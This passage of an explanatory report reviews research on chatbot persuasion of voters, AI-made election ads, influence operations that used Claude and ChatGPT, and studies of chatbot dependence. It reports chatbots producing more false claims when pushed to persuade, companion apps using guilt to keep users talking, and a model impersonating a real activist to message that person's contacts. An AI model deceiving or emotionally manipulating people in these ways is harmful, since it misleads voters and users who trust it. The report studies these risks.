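Instructions mattered about as much. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies did worse than the bare instruction: appealing to the participant's moral values, and deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners encourage people to talk about their own experiences.

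Personal details made surprisingly little difference. Governments and journalists have worried for years about *microtargeting*, in which a campaign writes a different message for each kind of voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. No method increased persuasion by more than one point.

Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) is the best-known evidence on the other side. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent was given a few facts about them, such as their age, education and political leanings. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information, and about as persuasive when it didn't. People who received the same information about their opponents were no more persuasive for it.

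Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the large gain from conversation in the *Science* study. The evidence suggests that personal details may help in some settings but are not the main reason chatbots persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate deserves the most weight because they tested several methods on far more people.

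### More facts, less accuracy

The same researchers counted the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations and checked 466,769 of those claims, using an AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

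About 81% of claims were accurate, but the settings that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructing that version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the study.

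David Rand, a senior author of the study, offered an explanation in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. He said a model pressed for more and more evidence eventually runs out of genuine evidence and starts "making up claims".

Falsehoods appear to be a side effect of this pressure rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell a little but it became no more persuasive. An honest persuader with plenty of material might therefore do just as well as a dishonest one. But the audience doesn't punish the dishonest one. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found almost no correlation between how much of what a persuader said was false and whether participants thought it had lied or made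 things up.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

That later study, from June 2026, also supplied a baseline that earlier work had lacked. Average internet users are a weak comparison for persuasive skill, so the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6. The researchers then gave the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters made about 50% more factual claims but remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

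The AI did lose its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. A debater typically wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, whereas the unrestricted AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. Under the restriction, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage thus seems to come largely from how fast it can produce relevant material, and might be much smaller in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at once.

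In a separate test, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These results cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI persuasion. They don't refute it, because the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and few people would say that giving pennies to a children's charity is against the donor's interests.

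Most of the effect on political opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before they vote or contact them repeatedly.

### Candidates, petitions and conspiracy theories

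In a paper that *Nature* published alongside the *Science* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before three national elections. Most people already have a view of a well-known politician, whereas their opinions about policy are often loosely held. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The pro-Harris effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements in the two previous presidential elections.

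In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect was also in double figures in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect was smaller in the American experiment on Trump and Harris, most likely because almost everyone had made up their minds about the candidates long before. About a third of that smaller effect lasted a month.

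The trial also supports the idea that much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from factual claims. Waldron reports that the model became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped it from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts.

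Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that were best at changing opinions did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature.

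The likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition, but mostly drew signatures from people who already did. Studies that measure only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to mobilise a party's existing supporters. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and a chatbot may be much worse at getting people to do something difficult.

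*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether the same persuasive ability could correct false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered those particular reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell considerably and was still lower two months later. A review of nine such trials, cited by Velez and colleagues, found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations.

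Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, repeated the exercise before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply being told the claims were wrong. The people with the strongest beliefs changed the most.

These trials undermine the common view that committed believers ignore evidence. They also show why a developer can't simply remove a model's ability to persuade. That ability can be used to mislead people, but a chatbot also needs it to convince someone that the moon landing wasn't a hoax. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is less clear for the most persuasive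 chatbots in the *Science* study, which made 20 or more claims in a few minutes. Nearly a third of those claims were wrong, and people can't properly inspect that many in so little time.

### From one conversation to an election

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps. A voter must first *receive* a message and then *accept* it. Most of the experiments measure acceptance among people whom the researchers paid to receive the message.

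The size of the shift in the whole electorate is roughly the effect of a conversation multiplied by the share of voters who have one. Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved the imaginary referendum by 21 points. Suppose that a campaign gets 5% of voters to hold a similar conversation just before polling day:

21 points × 0.05 = 1.05 points

In an electorate of ten million, reaching 5% of voters means half a million conversations and 105,000 extra votes for the campaign's side, enough to decide a close referendum. If only one voter in 200 has the conversation, the shift falls to about a tenth of a percentage point. If the campaign reaches 5% of voters a month before the vote and a third of the effect lasts, the shift is about 0.35 points.

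These estimates are generous because they assume that nobody argues for the other side and that voters' opinions are as easy to change as opinions on basic income. A conversation about a presidential candidate would probably have a far smaller effect.

The share of voters a message reaches matters a lot because it varies widely. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. If so, a propagandist would gain more from reaching a larger audience than from using a more persuasive chatbot.

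In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. They still considered chatbots a limited threat, because a campaign can easily buy more advertising but not more conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This improvement lowers the cost of persuading voters who talk to a chatbot, but it doesn't get more voters to start a conversation.

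People already talk to chatbots every day without being paid. About half of American adults use them, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Participants in the *Science* study also kept talking for longer than they had to.

But people mostly talk to chatbots about things other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Nearly 6% involved politics and social issues more broadly. People who raise politics also probably follow it closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

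*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. This is a fair challenge, but a one-point shift would be very hard to detect in an election result. Campaigns have also only begun to experiment with AI that holds text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

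The objection about paid participants is strong for now. The laboratory effects are real, but they were measured in people who had already agreed to listen. The objection would weaken if many more undecided voters began asking chatbots how to vote, since they would be choosing the kind of open conversation that works so well in experiments.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers can also avoid relying on paid participants by experimenting on people who don't know they are being studied. A team at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For several months the team posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. They did not ask the members or the volunteer moderators for permission, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

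The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Some accounts had used invented personal histories to support their arguments. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers had used a model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

The researchers replied that they had reviewed the comments before posting them and that telling people about the experiment would have made it unrealistic. They also thought the danger of AI persuasion was serious enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. Because the team withdrew its results, they are not reliable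 evidence of how persuasive chatbots are.

The argument from realism has some force, because people do behave differently when they know someone is studying them. But members of the forum had agreed to hear opposing views from other people, not to be lied to by a program posing as a rape victim. The deception may also have been unnecessary, since in Chen and colleagues' experiment, chatbots that claimed to be human were no more persuasive than those that said they were AI.

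Velez and colleagues' trial shows that researchers can learn a lot with participants' consent. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not what the chatbot would try to persuade them of. Knowing this much may have made some of them more suspicious, but that is a small drawback compared with experimenting on people without their consent.

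## AI-made propaganda and election advertising

Propagandists and election campaigns have to find their own audiences, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had mostly agreed to listen. Many propagandists and campaigns now use AI, which lets one person do work that used to need a team. But most of the AI-made propaganda that investigators have caught seems to have reached few people.

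### What people expected

An *influence operation* is a covert, coordinated effort to shift opinion in a target population. In October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, researchers from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought 30 experts together to discuss how language models might change such operations. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, sorted the possible changes into three groups:

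- **Actors:** Cheaper text would attract more propagandists, and firms that sell propaganda for hire would become more important.
- **Behaviour:** Campaigns would grow, and propagandists might try new tactics such as chatbots that talk to people one at a time.
- **Content:** Messages would become more persuasive, especially when the propagandist didn't know the target's language or culture well. They would also be harder to discover. Investigators often catch a campaign because it pastes the same text everywhere, and a model can word each post differently.

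Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but unsure exactly how. They listed what an operation needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the material, and an audience that believes it. A text generator alone does little to provide the last two.

The World Economic Forum published a more alarming forecast in January 2024, at the start of a year in which much of the world would vote. Its *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation (falsehoods spread by mistake or on purpose) as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The ranking came from a survey of about 1,500 experts, so it is evidence of what they feared.

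### The 2024 elections

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. It was the best-known AI deception of that year. Biden won the primary easily. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and described it as a warning about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The recording cost about $150, but Kramer still needed a list of phone numbers and a company to place the calls.

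Some of the year's most striking fakes were hardly deceptive. NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar published a fake video of the dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. Suharto had died in 2008, so few Indonesians could have mistaken it for a real endorsement.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reviewed the elections as they happened and counted 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. According to VICE, the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European results. It later found no sign that AI had changed the outcome of the US election, but concluded that AI fakes had amplified other disinformation and inflamed political debate. In *Part V*, the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies, drew on about 42 weeks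 of data and found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the US election.

These reviews are good evidence against the upheaval some people had predicted, but they can't rule out a small effect. The warnings may also have helped. Experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that safeguards and new laws had limited the damage. For example, Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services.

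### What the $187 million paid for

Advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to figures from the journalism institute Poynter that Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

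Deck's short item doesn't explain how the ads were counted, but the count closely matches the work of the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising and found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in 2024. According to the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its staff find these ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following reports from journalists and the tracking firm AdImpact, and checking ads whose pictures look AI-made. The group includes ads on broadcast television, internet-connected television and online. AdImpact estimates how much the sponsor spent on each ad.

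The totals therefore mostly reflect the price of showing the ads rather than making them. An ad counts in full even if AI produced only a few seconds of it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that the uses ranged from a handshake that replaced stock footage to a candidate's likeness. Wesleyan considers its totals an undercount because its staff can't always tell when an ad uses AI. The totals also exclude fakes that people post for free.

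Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion in total political ad spending, so AI-generated ads made up less than 2% of it.

Wesleyan's three counts show the number of ads rising while the labelled share fell:

| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
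| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The May figures come partly from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October share comes from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The true share with a disclaimer was probably lower still, since disclaimers are among the things Wesleyan's staff search for.

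No federal rule requires a label on AI-generated political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, according to the legal guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and a few states prohibit some material. Enforcement has barely begun. In July, OPB (2026) reported that Oregon was investigating whether a losing congressional candidate had posted AI videos without the required disclosure, a test of the state's two-year-old law.

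### Labelled ads and deceptive ads

We can't tell from the missing labels how many ads were deceptive, because an AI picture of a handshake misleads nobody about a candidate even without a label, and a labelled ad can still show an opponent doing something that never happened.

Several such ads depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran one in which a lifelike Talarico rewrote the Book of Genesis to include six genders. Dale Leal reports that the ad drew on remarks Talarico had really made but placed them in an invented scene, and that a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee ran an ad in which an artificial Talarico read out the candidate's old social media posts. That ad carried the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes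 blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more, including one that showed Talarico alarming a woman with three children. PolitiFact confirmed that the events in the group's ads were not real.

Paxton and the party committee didn't hide their involvement, so their ads were not influence operations. But the ads could still mislead a viewer who missed the notice or mistook the scene for a real recording. Neither the $187 million figure nor Wesleyan's totals separate potentially misleading ads from harmless ones, so neither measures deception.

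Using AI in this way may also be risky for the advertiser. In a poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sarah Kreps, who had surveyed readers of GPT-2's fake news, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own.

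In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) describes Talarico, who won, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Javaid also reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

An election result cannot establish the claim in that article's headline. The campaign's most conspicuous use of AI was not enough to elect the candidate who paid for it, but Republicans lost heavily across the country, and an ad can win votes for a candidate who still loses. Measuring the ad's effect would take a controlled experiment.

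Campaigns may next use AI to choose audiences as well as to make pictures. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very specific groups. The experiments on personalised messages suggest the gain may be modest.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Companies that sell AI models can sometimes see an influence operation before the public does, because the operators use the model to prepare it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine operations that used its model Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and attributed each operation as far as it could.

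Anthropic rated most of them on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One material stays within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories indicate wider public exposure.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main target | What they used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian speaker linked to Russian foreign intelligence | Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
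| A French advertising agency | Readers on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| A technology company in Istanbul | Malaysian voters | Software to profile voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Writing and editing news | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreign audiences | Campaign plans, manuals and fake personas | Three |
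| One person in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | Batches of invented news | Three |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonating an activist, profiling people and writing posts | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Kenyan social media users | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Opinion on Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood, and UN bodies | Reports, testimony and files on critics | Three |

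The categories describe how material spread, not how many people saw or believed it. Anthropic can't follow an operation once the material leaves Claude, and it has few audience figures. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It also had 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others to comment on them. Most of the articles that Anthropic found drew little visible response. The Kenyan tweets apparently reached no real audience. Anthropic found videos like those from Bangladesh on several platforms, but no sign that they had spread beyond the channels that posted them.

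State media reached the most people. The Central African operation worked through an established radio station that broadcast daily, and Russian outlets published or aired some of the text that their suppliers had written with Claude. Even there, Anthropic gives a view count for only one post, which had about 2,000 views, and it couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude.

The forecasts about who would use AI for propaganda have proved largely accurate. Businesses selling influence ran two of the nine operations, and the French agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. The person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program to produce at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, which would once have required several writers.

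Goldstein and colleagues' predictions about content are harder to confirm. Anthropic did not test whether Claude's text persuaded anyone, and varied wording didn't always protect an operation from detection. The French network adjusted its tone for different regions, but its sites once published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The timing helped to expose them.

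Propagandists also used Claude for a lot of ordinary office work. The operator in the Central African Republic used it to write employment contracts that required political loyalty and to decide which staff to keep. Claude refused some requests, including one to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but the operator carried on with less direct accusations.

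### The operations in OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a similar mixture of propaganda and paperwork. One operation, run from Russia, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It had set up a research centre in the region under a false identity. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians and seem to have written much of its published research themselves.

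The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In those reports they said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, a claim they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. But Bot Mutiny says that OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. If so, this is the most successful of the recent cases, and it depended heavily on human employees and real news outlets.

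The second operation came from Iran. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They too looked for publications that already had readers. By contrast, a Russian campaign built around its own fake think tank appears to have reached relatively small audiences, OpenAI reported that August in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

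All this evidence comes from operations that the companies caught. Anthropic stopped some of its cases before they could build an audience, which partly explains the low reach. Neither company can monitor a propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The companies also benefit from being seen to stop misuse, though that gives them no obvious reason to understate how far an operation spread.

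### Is the supply of falsehoods the problem?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted much of this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They considered three reasons to expect AI to worsen misinformation and thought all three were overblown.

The first reason is that although AI can produce far more falsehoods, the internet already contained more than anyone could read. Most people see little misinformation, and a small, highly partisan minority consumes most of it. Those people want material that supports their side and can easily find it. More supply doesn't create demand or give people more time to read.

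The second is quality. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with photo editing software, but often didn't bother, because an old photograph with a false caption worked well enough. People also judge a claim partly by its source, and better prose doesn't give an unknown website a reputation.

The third is personalisation. A model can write a different message for every reader, but someone still has to deliver each message to the right person. Simon and colleagues doubted that tailored messages were much more persuasive than generic ones.

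The 2026 cases strongly support the argument about quantity. Almost 9,000 articles in 20 languages attracted few readers, while a radio station with existing listeners gave its operator a real audience. The Malaysian case suggests why people keep paying for material that hardly anyone reads. The company's software could generate artificial views, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. High view counts may satisfy a client even if no voter has changed their mind.

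The argument has two weaknesses. Demand can rise, because people look for information when something frightening happens, and a false story can reach them before a reliable one does. Low demand also matters less when the target is a small group. The operation linked to the Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where persuading a few diplomats could matter more than thousands of views. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

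### Fake accounts that answer back

Simon and colleagues wrote mainly about content, but AI can now also run the accounts that spread it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that remember earlier conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond. Such a group could make a fringe opinion look popular, and people tend to take an opinion more seriously if many others seem to share it. The accounts would also build their own audience, which would partly answer the objection about distribution. But the paper is a forecast and does not measure a working swarm's effect on voters.

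Anthropic's cases contain parts of this design. The Malaysian software made its accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before using them. The operation linked to the Iranian opposition went further by having Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with that person's contacts, who apparently didn't know. The accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people.

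The audience was only thirty people, but they had a reason to trust the sender. This is close to the one-on-one chatbots that Goldstein and colleagues had imagined, and it resembles the conditions under which chatbots persuade people in experiments. The operators got around the problem of demand by exploiting a relationship that already existed. The number of relationships a propagandist can take over limits this tactic far more than the cost of writing does.

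### Falsehoods written for chatbots

Propagandists can also try to reach people through chatbots that those people already trust. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, has few human visitors, and some researchers suspect that it is meant mainly for software. If a chatbot is trained on these pages or finds them in a web search, it may repeat their claims to someone who has never heard of the network.

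Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that four chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation in about 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in about 8%. The references appeared mostly when few reliable sources had covered the subject.

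The questions probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about particular falsehoods that the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the falsehood was true or asked for help promoting it. The lower figure is likely closer to what an ordinary user would see. Both studies are well over a year old, and newer chatbots may perform differently.

This tactic solves more of the distribution problem than fake news sites do, because the chatbot delivers the message. Someone still has to ask about the subject, and most people never ask about an obscure claim about Ukraine. The risk is greatest just after a sudden event, when many people have questions and reliable reporters have published little. The French agency wrote its articles to rank higher in search results, which might also have helped chatbots find them, although Anthropic does not report that any chatbot did.

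### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them. Once people know that a recording could be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the *liar's dividend* in a 2019 paper on deepfakes. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris in Detroit was AI-made, although thousands of people attended and many filmed it.

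Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that this is a bigger worry than people being "duped by something that is AI generated". Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, raised a related concern with Rogelberg, that voters who don't know what to believe may stop believing anything. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. A false denial is easier to believe when so many people expect fakes.

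Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, presented more than 15,000 American adults with a real scandal involving a politician. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video.

That is fairly reassuring about video evidence, but the researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was common. A denial that failed then might succeed now. This is a problem for the capability critics, because their warnings about convincing fakes also make real recordings easier to dismiss. Labels on AI-made ads don't solve it, since viewers still can't tell whether an unlabelled video is real. A *digital provenance* standard, one of the measures Goldstein and colleagues listed, could help more. Under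 such a standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from, which the owner of a genuine recording can use as evidence. The record would help only if viewers checked it, and someone secretly filming a politician might have good reason to leave it out.

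## Measuring dependence on chatbots

A company with a popular chatbot already has the audience that propagandists struggle to find, with hundreds of millions of people returning every week. Capability critics worry that such a company could profit by making its product hard to stop using. It is hard to tell whether this is happening, because people also return to products that are good for them.

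### What economists mean by addiction

Economists call a product addictive if using it today makes people want it more tomorrow (*habit formation*) and people use it more than they would like to (a *self-control problem*). Nicotine meets both conditions. Habit formation alone may be harmless. For example, people who practise the piano tend to play more later.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured both effects for phones. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then tried two interventions, choosing at random who received each:

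- **Payments:** For three weeks, people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence of habit formation.
- **Limits:** People could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do this, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay to be locked out of their own apps.

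The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 31% less on average, or 48 minutes less a day. This is a larger reduction than the limits achieved, probably in part because people underestimated their future use and so didn't see the whole problem. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

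In their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that this overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in lost welfare. But they cite estimates that a single platform is worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can use a product too much and still be better off with it. The 31% figure comes from a study of adults during the first year of the pandemic. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, which phone companies rarely do.

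The brief also distinguishes engaging features from addictive ones. People would choose an engaging feature in advance, but would rather not have an addictive one, even though they use it in the moment. Both increase the time people spend, so a company can't tell from usage figures alone which kind it has built. Some cases are fairly clear, though, such as emotional manipulation, which few users would ask for in advance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, describes an audit of six companion apps. Five responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, and these tactics kept people talking for longer.

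How much a company gains from longer conversations depends on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more when people chat longer. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat adds to the company's computing costs without directly adding revenue, although customers with a strong habit are more likely to renew.

### The closest equivalent for chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the full method for chatbots, so there is no equivalent of the 31% figure. The closest study is Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, paid at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

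Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, as habit formation would predict. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. Participants could not set their own limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had been using AI more than they wanted. It also excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most dependent users.

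The results on loneliness were clearer. Over the two weeks, loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks later. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. These findings are surprising because 84% of participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, not companionship. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers suggest that a chatbot can displace human contact even when people use it only for recipes or work.

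These effects are small, and giving up AI did not significantly change people's emotional state or general well-being. Participants knew what they had given up, which may have prompted some to make more effort to see friends. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment cannot fully make up for the missing answers.

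### The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab

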